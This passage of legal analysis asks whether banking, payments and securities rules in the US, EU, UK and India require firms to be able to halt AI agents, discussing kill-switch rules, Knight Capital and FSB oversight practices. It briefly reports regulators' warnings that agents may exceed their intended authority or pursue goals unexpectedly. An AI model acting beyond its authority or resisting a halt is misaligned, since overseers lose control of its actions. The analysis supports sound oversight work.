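In September 2018, five American financial regulators declared jointly that their guidance creates no enforceable obligations. Petitioners then asked for a formal rule, so that future officials couldn't abandon the policy. The Federal Reserve adopted one for the banks it supervises (*Role of Supervisory Guidance*, 2021). Under the rule, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the Federal Reserve may not take enforcement action on that ground. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in January 2021 that it had adopted a similar rule (OCC, 2021).

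Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice. One critic thought that "human beings" would struggle to distinguish a criticism based on guidance from one that merely refers to it. The Federal Reserve disagreed, saying that banks need not follow guidance but may find it useful. But the critic has a point, because if an examiner tells a bank that its agent has no stop mechanism and mentions guidance that recommends one, the bank will probably add it without asking whether it has to.

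Following guidance also doesn't guarantee that a bank will avoid criticism from examiners. One commenter asked for a safe harbour, meaning a promise that examiners would not criticise a bank for doing what the guidance described. The Federal Reserve refused because its examples are general and examiners have to consider each bank's circumstances. Examiners could therefore still find a bank's agent controls inadequate for its business, even if it had copied them from an example of good practice.

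The banking agencies' safety and soundness guidelines are an exception, because they can create binding obligations. Congress authorised the agencies to set these standards by "regulation or guideline", and the 2021 rule does not change the guidelines' legal status. A lawyer therefore has to check which statute a guideline rests on before dismissing it as advice.

A newer rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, limits what examiners can demand when they find a weakness. In it, the OCC (2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, set a common standard for a "matter requiring attention", a finding that goes to the bank's board and that the bank must correct. Since 2 November 2026, examiners at the two agencies have been able to issue one only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or for certain imprudent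 practices. A practice qualifies only if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

Suppose an examiner finds that a national bank can't stop its refund agent. Guidance might help show what prudent banks generally do, but the examiner would also need facts about financial harm. A run of bad $50 refunds would barely reduce a large bank's capital, so the examiner could make only a "supervisory observation", which the bank has no obligation to act on. An agent that moves the bank's own funds between accounts would be a stronger case. The agencies accept that a significant risk of disruption through a bank's information systems may sometimes qualify, depending on its likelihood, its severity and any other controls that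 reduce it. They also set a lower threshold for riskier and more complex banks, where examiners can look at harm to a single product or line of business.

The change is too recent to show how examiners will behave. Consumer Finance Monitor expects that they will have to connect each finding to a material financial risk, not just identify a faulty policy, but doubts that anyone can yet tell whether practice will change much. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule, but according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), it adopted comparable standards through guidance.

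### The European Union

European financial guidelines aren't binding, but a binding law requires banks and insurers to try to follow them. Article 16 of the European Banking Authority's (EBA) founding regulation requires supervisors and financial institutions to "make every effort" to comply with the EBA's guidelines and recommendations. EIOPA, its counterpart for insurance and pensions, describes its own guidelines in the same terms. The Finnish supervisor, FIN-FSA, stresses in *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European Supervisory Authorities* that this duty comes directly from EU regulations. National supervisors have two months to say whether they will comply and, if not, to explain why.

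If an EBA guideline called for a way to interrupt automated payments, a bank would have to make every effort to comply, and would be wise to record its reasons if it did something else. This isn't an absolute duty to have the override, though. A bank might well have made every effort if it tried and failed to get an override from its supplier, then limited the agent to drafting payments for staff to send.

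Guidance outside finance can matter too, because of *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989). A Brussels labour tribunal hearing Grimaldi's dispute with Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what effect two European Commission recommendations on occupational diseases had. The court held that recommendations don't bind and can't give individuals rights to enforce. But national courts must take them into consideration when deciding disputes, particularly if the recommendations help to interpret national measures that implement them or are meant to supplement binding European law.

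*Grimaldi* helps the argument for an implied duty. A customer can't sue a bank for ignoring a recommendation to install a stop mechanism. But if the recommendation supplements a binding provision that requires the bank to control its systems, a court must consider the recommendation when deciding what "control" means. The court may still decide that "control" doesn't require a stop mechanism.

The court also said that a measure's title doesn't determine its nature. A judge has to look at the content to decide whether the measure is intended to bind, even if the institution calls it a recommendation.

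In 2017 the French banking federation tested these limits by challenging the French supervisor's announcement that it complied with EBA guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products. The court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, thought the guidelines were invalid, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-911/19* (2021). The judges disagreed and found that the guidelines fell within the powers that EU legislators had given the EBA, as Agence Europe's *Court interprets scope of European Banking Authority’s powers* reports. The judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), also confirmed the duty to make every effort and the duty of national courts to consider the guidelines.

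A few months earlier, in a Bulgarian case, the court had applied the *Grimaldi* duty to an EBA recommendation. Hubkova (2021) calls that step "quite mechanical" in substance and finds the resulting legal effects confusing. Gentile (2021) argues that the two judgments leave the effects of such non-binding EU measures unclear. A bank's lawyer can therefore be sure that a court must consider a guideline, but not how much weight the court will give it.

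### The United Kingdom

British financial regulation separates rules from guidance more sharply, and it holds individual managers accountable for much of what falls between the two. The FCA's Handbook marks rules with an R and guidance with a G. The FCA can't discipline a firm merely for departing from guidance, and the departure creates no presumption that the firm has broken a rule. Customers can sue over breaches of many FCA rules, but not over guidance.

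Following guidance protects a firm more in Britain than it does under the Federal Reserve. If a firm follows FCA guidance in the circumstances it covers, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with the related part of the rule. The FCA also has evidential provisions, marked E, which fall between guidance and rules. Breaching one isn't an offence in itself, but the FCA can rely on the breach as evidence that the firm broke the related rule.

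The most important text for overrides may be an FCA conduct rule for senior managers. It requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business for which they are responsible "is controlled effectively", and unlike guidance, it is binding. If a British bank's AI refund agent ran out of control for a weekend, the FCA could ask the responsible manager whether she knew how to stop it, who was on call, and when anyone had last tested the stop mechanism.

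Guidance helps determine what was reasonable. A manager who had read the FCA's November 2026 expectations for agents and ignored them would need a good explanation. One who had considered an override, found that the agent could only draft refunds for staff to approve, and recorded why she didn't add one would be in a much better position. The rule requires only reasonable steps, so it leaves room for controls other than an override, and an agent that goes wrong doesn't automatically put the manager in breach.

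### Licence conditions and contracts

A regulator can make advice binding on an individual firm. The FCA can attach requirements to a firm's permission to do business. If a payment company wanted to let an agent send customers' money, the FCA could require a tested way to stop it before the agent went live. The company would then breach the requirement if it removed that control, even if the idea came from non-binding guidance. American regulators can also enforce conditions they impose on individual banks, and the Federal Reserve's 2021 rule leaves that power in place.

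Contracts can also make guidance binding between companies. A bank might require its software supplier to follow a named piece of guidance on agents. If the supplier then delivers an agent that the bank can't halt, the bank can demand a correction or claim damages. The supervisor isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it, and the bank's customers usually can't either. But the clause helps with Addressee, because it gives the bank a right to the mechanism its supervisor expects it to have.

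Insurers can add their own terms. Htin describes liability insurance as an emerging regulator of AI risk in the United States, because firms will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves them in premiums. An insurer could also refuse to cover an agent that nobody can stop.

### The tugs without radios

A court can also decide, after an accident, that a sensible organisation would have taken a precaution that no rule required. In the classic American example, two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928.

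In the Second Circuit case *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were each towing three barges. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By the next noon the wind had risen to a gale, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey. Both crews survived. The owners of the barges and their coal cargo sued.

A radio station at Arlington had broadcast forecasts of worsening winds. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the forecast, although the first tow's example also influenced those who followed. The tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* missed the forecast because their owner had supplied no radios and the crews' private sets weren't working.

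The tugs' owner could fairly say that most of the industry also went without radios, since only one company equipped its tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, in a passage that Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for economics students. A suitable set was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". The tugs' owner didn't bear the whole loss, because the barges had also been unfit for the voyage.

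A company that runs an agent without a stop resembles the tug owner in some ways. The basic device is available and often cheap, since a program that refuses further tool calls is easy to build. Most of the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* have a documented pause or stop. After *The T. J. Hooper*, a company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors' agents also lack a stop.

But a radio gives warnings, so it is closer to a monitor that alerts staff when the agent is misbehaving than to an override. Hand also had good reason to think that a radio would have saved the barges, because other masters had received the forecast and taken shelter. Someone suing over an agent would have to show that an employee would have noticed the problem and used the override in time. In many of the incidents that Perez reviewed, a stop was available and nobody used it, so a defendant could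 argue that an override would not have prevented the harm.

The kind of loss also matters. The barges and coal were physical property, and the case arose from shipping contracts and the duty to provide a seaworthy vessel. American and British courts are much more reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, the kind most office agents cause. The analogy is therefore stronger for an agent that controls a crane or orders medication than for one that pays refunds. A customer who loses money because of a bank's agent may do better with a claim for breach of contract.

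### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Hand didn't need guidance to reach the decision, but a later claimant could use guidance to show that a precaution was known, practical and expected. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can be enough to establish negligence, but guidance is only evidence for the court to weigh along with the danger and the cost of the precaution.

In another case about a barge, in 1947, Hand expressed that balance as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

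*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

In an invented example, a clinic uses an agent to send repeat prescriptions to a pharmacy. Each year there is a 1% chance that it will send wrong doses all afternoon, causing injuries worth £1 million. A stop would cost £2,000 a year and prevent half of that harm, so its expected benefit is 1% of £500,000, or £5,000 a year. Since that is more than the stop would cost, the clinic would be negligent not to have it. If staff were so slow that the stop would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the benefit would fall to £1,000, and the formula wouldn't require the stop.

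Htin doubts that courts can apply this formula to much of human oversight, because nobody can put a sensible price on checking an AI system that detects patterns in medical scans that doctors can't see. A stop control is easier to price, because a court can ask an engineer what it would have cost, and nobody has to understand the model. It is harder to estimate how often staff would have used the control in time.

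Htin proposes that when a developer's system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume negligence unless the developer can document that it followed a recognised framework. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Texas already protects developers from some liability under its AI law if they comply with NIST's framework or another nationally recognised one. The NIST framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, so the Texas law gives developers a legal reason to include an override, even though the framework itself is voluntary.

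A defendant may also argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries and American negligence law, rejects this defence where only the way the harm came about was novel or obscure. The point is particularly strong for overrides, because a clinic can know that its agent might fail, and that someone may need to stop it, without predicting how it will fail. But the courts have had little chance to decide such questions, and Interface says it is "yet to be seen" how they will apply tort law to autonomous agents.

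### Does this bypass lawmaking?

Treating guidance as a source of duties can look like a way around the legislature. A regulator normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider objections and defend the result in court. If it can instead publish an opinion about agents and then tell banks that "effective control" has always required a stop button, it gets the effect of a rule with much less work. Banks have complained about this for years. In the consultation before the Federal Reserve's 2021 rule, one commenter wanted regulators to withdraw any guidance that functioned as a rule but hadn't gone through rulemaking. Before the 2026 rule, another argued that heavy use of examiners' findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision of individual banks. The OCC and FDIC broadly agreed with the supporters of reform.

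The best reply is that if a binding text requires control, lawmakers have already imposed the duty. A bank that replaces thirty clerks with an agent has chosen to change what it must do to stay in control. Few would argue that banks needed a new law before they had to lock their computer rooms as well as their vaults. Guidance gives the bank notice of how its supervisor reads the duty, which the bank might otherwise first learn in an enforcement case. Writing a new rule for every new technology also takes time, and opponents of the 2026 changes pointed out that regulations had failed to keep up with banks' products before the 2008 financial crisis.

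The reply works only when the guidance rests on a binding text whose words can reasonably be read that way. It supports requiring a bank to be able to halt an agent that is sending out money. It gives much less support to requiring that the halt take effect within 60 seconds, because the word "control" does not imply that number. The Federal Reserve has accepted a version of this limit. It intends to use fewer numerical thresholds in guidance and to make clear that any it does use are only examples. A regulator that wants every bank to meet a particular time limit should propose a rule and let the banks object to it.

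## Express kill-switch rules in securities trading

European securities law already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out this requirement and the other systems these firms need. It has applied since January 2018 and binds firms directly. The regulation doesn't mention AI agents, so the main doubt is whether an agent's trading falls within it.

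### The European kill function

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to withdraw immediately, in an emergency, "any or all of its unexecuted orders" from some or all of the trading venues it uses, including orders that clients send through the firm. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. If a firm has 900 of these on three exchanges and a faulty algorithm sent 200 of them, the firm must be able to withdraw all 900, only the 200, or only those on one exchange. It therefore has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order.

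Cancelling orders doesn't fully stop an algorithm's trading. Completed trades stand, and the algorithm can send new orders a second later. Article 14 addresses the second problem by requiring arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the trading system where appropriate. The firm must be able to do this without creating disorderly trading conditions. It must also have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions, which is roughly what a safe state means for a trading firm.

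Article 15 also requires the trading system to shut itself off once a strategy has executed a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The regulation requires cancellation to be immediate but sets no other time limit on it. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", though a recital softens this by allowing for reasonable efficiency and expense. The regulation therefore sets a numerical limit on part of the detection time but leaves the decision time to the firm.

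Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does, but the regulation does not specify who operates it. While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor them in real time. The firm must also have a written policy on using the kill function and periodically test its out-of-hours contact procedures so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

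*Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button for all of them. A single decision by the firm should still be enough to withdraw every order, or any subset of them, immediately.

A firm that rents its trading software still has the duty, because Article 4 keeps it fully responsible for software it buys or outsources. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says contracts should give the firm an unconditional ability to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help. A firm that rents an AI agent to trade would therefore struggle to justify letting only the vendor switch it off. Article 4 is binding, but the briefing isn't, and firms don't have to explain why they depart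 from it.

### Automatic limits in the American rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule, usually called the Market Access Rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including orders they pass on for customers.

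The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify every year that the whole system complies.

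The rule does not expressly require that a person be able to halt trading. Its specific financial controls are automatic limits that must work before an order reaches the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that a broker does not comply if it lets a bad order through and then immediately tries to cancel it, because the order might execute first. A broker with only the European kill function would therefore break the American rule.

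The staff answers come closer to an override when they say that a broker giving customers market access must be able to monitor its controls directly and adjust them in real time. Someone who can cut a desk's trading limit to zero can, in effect, stop the desk. However, these answers are the staff's views, not rules, and the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved them.

Any broader American duty has to come from the rule's general clause, which requires "risk management controls and supervisory procedures" reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access. The SEC's first case under the rule suggests that this clause requires at least some of what the European kill-function rule does, though a broker's lawyer could point out that the SEC, unlike European lawmakers, didn't write a kill function into its text.

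### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital Americas accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a mistake in installing software cost the company more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The code ran on SMARS, a router that split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

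Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and the company had no procedure requiring anyone to check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the shares already traded.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions, which works out as:

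*$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute*

That averages about $170,000 a second, although the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

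People noticed the problem almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the SMARS router was still connected to the market, even though disconnecting it wouldn't have required understanding the fault. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

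The SEC found that Knight had broken the general clause of Rule 15c3-5, partly because its technology staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. This is good evidence for an implied duty, since the SEC applied a text about controls and procedures to the decision to disconnect a system. The evidence is limited, though, because the SEC criticised the lack of guidance on disconnecting and did not find that Knight lacked the technical means. Much of the order concerns missing automatic controls, such as a comparison between orders entering and leaving SMARS. Knight also settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reading.

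The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its systems. Knight had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average, while trading that morning.

The European kill function would probably have done little for Knight on its own. It cancels orders that haven't executed, but Knight's losses came from orders that had, and the faulty server would have kept sending more. The European limit on repeated executions is better suited to this kind of loop. ESMA now also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the size of the parent order, a count that Power Peg no longer kept. A human stop would still have been useful for faults nobody had set a limit for. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data, and afterwards it fixed only that particular problem.

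### India's exchange-level switch

India appears to place a kill switch with stock exchanges, further from the trader. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set up a framework for small investors who trade by algorithm in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular to stock exchanges and brokers. King Stubb & Kasiva's *SEBI's New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading*, a law firm's summary, lists the ability to use a "kill switch" on malfunctioning algorithms, apparently as part of the exchanges' supervisory work. The framework has applied in full since 1 April 2026, following an extension that SEBI (2025) granted in September 2025.

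A switch at the exchange works even if the investor or broker can't be reached. But the exchange can block only the orders sent to it, so an agent that also trades elsewhere could continue there. The exchange's staff also may not know what the investor wanted the agent to do. A duty that falls only on the exchange doesn't give the investor a right to a stop button from the agent's supplier.

### When an AI agent counts as algorithmic trading

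The European rules apply to an agent only if it engages in algorithmic trading. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders along or process them without determining any trading parameters.

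| What the agent does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| Chooses shares, sets prices and quantities, and sends the orders | Yes |
| Does the same, but a trader approves each order | Yes, according to ESMA |
| Points out an opportunity, and a trader decides on the order and places it by hand | No |
| Places one order exactly as the customer specified | Probably not |
| Places one order but chooses the moment itself | Probably |

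Trading by a language model fairly clearly counts as algorithmic trading, although the definition was not written with language models in mind. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA describes an algorithm as a computerised set of "instructions or rules" that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. ESMA also counts strategies driven by machine learning as algorithmic trading, and tells firms to consider the risks of trading signals that generative AI produces. This weakens a possible objection that a language model's choices come from training and not from written rules.

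Some firms say they don't trade algorithmically because a person authorises every order. ESMA replies that the algorithm has still determined the order's parameters, so the rules apply even if a person must approve each order. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls this a wide interpretation. It is hard to reconcile with the phrase "limited or no human intervention" if a trader studies each order and often changes it. A firm could argue this in court, but if it lost, it would have been trading without controls that the law required.

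An agent that only advises is outside the definition. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) excludes algorithms that only inform a trader of an opportunity, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. An agent that tells a client "this company looks cheap" is giving information. But if it fills in an order for 500 shares at €30 and the client only clicks "confirm", the agent has set the price and quantity, and ESMA's reasoning about approval gates seems to apply.

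The definition sets no minimum number of orders. Whether a single order meets it depends on how much the customer leaves the agent to decide. If she asks for 100 shares at €30 immediately, the agent has nothing to decide, but if she asks it to buy when the price looks good, it decides when to trade and probably how much to pay.

Many people who use trading agents have no duty under these rules, which are aimed at investment firms and certain other members of trading venues. If the kettle shop let an agent invest its spare cash, the shop wouldn't need a kill function, but its broker might. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016), a firm that executes an order generated by another party's algorithm is engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for compliance, but a firm that only forwards a client's order, without using an algorithm itself, is not. Brokers that let clients trade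 electronically under the broker's own code must also be able to stop those clients' orders. These rules don't give the shop a way to stop its agent, which could open an account with another broker if it had the credentials.

The sector's kill-switch rule already covers an investment firm's trading agent. The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement won't apply to that agent even when it takes effect in December 2027, because AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently among the Act's high-risk uses, as ESMA notes.

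Firms whose agents fall under the trading rules have other duties that may be harder to meet than providing a kill function. ESMA says that algorithms must be testable and controllable, and compliance staff must have a general understanding of how they work. A firm can show in an afternoon that its cancel button works, but it is much harder to show how an agent will behave in a falling market if the agent may act differently each time. ESMA also suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component or changing the kill-switch logic.

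The American rule needs no such definition. SEC staff say the rule's controls apply to all orders a broker sends to an exchange, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them, so a broker can't avoid the limits by calling its agent an assistant. Advice alone doesn't trigger the rule, because it isn't an order.

### FINRA's observations on AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers under the SEC, added AI agents as a topic in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), according to the law firm Debevoise's analysis, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports FINRA's warning that agents may act without a person's approval, go beyond their intended authority, mishandle sensitive data or be hard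 to audit. FINRA also warned about badly designed reward structures and gaps in agents' specialist knowledge.

These are cautiously worded observations. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the report as saying that generative AI "can implicate" rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing. If a broker uses AI in its own supervision, its procedures "may consider" whether the model is reliable and accurate. Debevoise describes more detailed practices for generative AI, such as keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors.

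The binding part is FINRA Rule 3110, the general rule on supervision. It requires each broker to have a supervisory system, with written procedures, reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA rules. The rule covers supervision of the firm's staff and its types of business, and although an AI agent isn't staff, the business it carries out is still the firm's.

Suppose a broker's AI agent adjusts clients' portfolios overnight. The broker doesn't break Rule 3110 merely by failing to keep a log of prompts. But if the agent makes unsuitable trades for a month, and nobody at the firm could have noticed or can explain why, FINRA could argue that the supervisory system wasn't reasonably designed. DLA Piper interprets the report to mean that firms should have at least some human oversight, adapted quality testing, or both. Periodic testing might meet that expectation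 without giving anyone a way to halt the agent, so Rule 3110 at most implies a duty to provide one.

FINRA's guidance page *Algorithmic Trading* says that firms using algorithmic strategies are subject to Rule 3110 and describes practices they "can employ". FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), also on algorithmic trading, says that a firm with a reasonable programme may still not foresee every failure, which supports the case for a human override.

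The Market Access Rule is binding, so a broker that rents its agent should pay particular attention to who sets the agent's limits. In the 2026 findings on its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA criticises firms that relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding how they worked, and firms that let an exchange set their financial thresholds without their involvement. A broker that left its agent's trading limits to the software supplier would be making the same mistake.

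## Guidance on control and oversight in banking, payments and insurance

The kill-switch rules for securities trading don't apply to an AI agent that a bank uses to refund disputed card charges. The texts that do apply mostly require control, oversight or resilience and let the bank decide how to achieve it. Two narrower provisions, on network connections and on blocking payment cards, come closer to requiring a stop.

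### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The fullest official text on agents in finance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose activities create no legal rights or obligations. The FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. The draft lists 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The FSB calls them a menu, says it doesn't intend to set an international standard, and warns that firms adopting them must still follow local law.

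Under Practice 10 of the draft, human oversight is meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". This requires much more than a committee reading a quarterly report. An employee who watches refunds go out on a screen but can't hold one back lacks the ability, and one who has to wait for a director's permission lacks the authority. To create the incentive, the FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, which gives them a reason to read a request before approving it.

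The draft then lists six common forms of oversight and lets the firm choose among them, although its earlier wording alone would seem to require the bank to have an override.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Is it a human override? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes, an approval gate |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors the AI | Only if they can act on the alert |
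| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Yes, if they can change the result |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Not by itself |
| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the AI | Yes |
| Contestability | Reconsider a decision after a customer appeals | Usually not, because it comes afterwards |

The FSB recommends human-in-command as the form of oversight for highly autonomous systems such as agents. A bank could do everything listed for human-in-command before launch and still have no way to stop an agent when a run goes wrong. A sensible bank would combine it with a kill switch, but the draft does not recommend combining them.

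The draft defines a kill switch broadly, as "mechanisms enabling human intervention to halt or constrain AI operations". These range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover of the work to people. The definition sets no time limit and doesn't require the mechanism to work without the model's cooperation.

The draft is more specific about agents that move money. It suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, keeping an audit trail, and restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out each payment. With that last restriction, an agent hardly needs an emergency stop for its payments, because no money leaves without an employee. But the restriction also makes payments much slower, since they can go out only as fast as employees can check them. If the bank's agent could prepare 360 refunds an hour and an employee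 could properly check 30, the bank would need twelve employees to keep up.

Other suggestions would make an override easier to use. Firms would give each agent its own identifier and only the permissions it needs, with access controls that can revoke those permissions in real time. They would log which tools the agent uses at each step, which the FSB says can help with kill switches and overrides. They would also review staff decisions for signs of trouble, such as an employee who approves everything or one who overrides the agent so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

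### What the FSB changed in October

The final version is stricter about agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a call for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for "clear, risk-based triggers" that determine when an agent must seek approval. The June draft had already suggested approval at "appropriate checkpoints" for high-risk actions, but a clear trigger is easier to check. If a bank decides that any refund above £500 needs approval, its supervisor can ask for a test refund of £501. However, the trigger only requires approval for refunds above that amount, so an agent could still issue a thousand bad refunds of £40 without approval.

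The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's and that the agent may interpret its goals in unexpected ways. This supports the case for an override, because a bank that thought of its agent as an employee might expect it to stop when told, as an employee usually would, and the new wording makes that expectation harder to defend.

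DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports further additions on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, and describes all 12 practices as voluntary. The practices may still matter in an inspection. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's note on the June draft, expects them to influence supervisors because they combine expectations already emerging among major regulators. A supervisor deciding whether a bank's oversight is "effective" can now compare it with an international list.

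### The American guidance that leaves agents out

American bank regulators took nearly the opposite approach. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. The new text excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast, according to Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* The agencies promised to ask banks how they use AI, but had not done so by early August, when Duffus and May wrote.

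The exclusion means an examiner can't use this guidance as a description of sound practice for the refund agent. The loss is limited because the guidance isn't binding, and model risk guidance is mainly about whether a bank can trust a model's output. A bank could thoroughly validate the model inside its agent and still have no way to halt the agent.

The exclusion doesn't change the bank's other duties. Duffus and May write that regulators expect each bank to apply its own risk and governance practices to whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The binding safety and soundness guidelines still apply, as do the laws on lending and consumer protection. The guidance may also cover part of a process that involves an agent. If an agent consults an ordinary statistical credit score before rejecting a loan, the guidance presumably still covers the score, though it doesn't cover the agent.

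The agencies said they excluded agents because the technology is too new. That doesn't mean agents are safe enough to run unsupervised, so it doesn't support a bank's argument that the agencies considered agents and chose to leave them alone. But the exclusion does weaken the argument for an implied duty, because an examiner who wants to show that prudent banks can halt their agents has to find the evidence elsewhere, perhaps in the NIST framework or in what large banks do. Duffus and May recommend the NIST framework and a free one for financial firms that the Treasury Department developed with the Cyber Risk Institute. They think few banks know about the Treasury framework.

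### British rules on controlling the business

British regulators have preferred to apply existing rules to AI. FCA data chief Jessica Rusu told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard found that five British bodies had produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with different legal tools.

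The most useful existing rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their business effectively. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly rejects disputed charges from Friday night to Monday morning while employees watch, unable to stop it. The bank would struggle to argue that the harm after the first few hours was unforeseeable. However, it could have met the duty without a way to stop the agent, by letting the agent recommend rejections and having staff decide.

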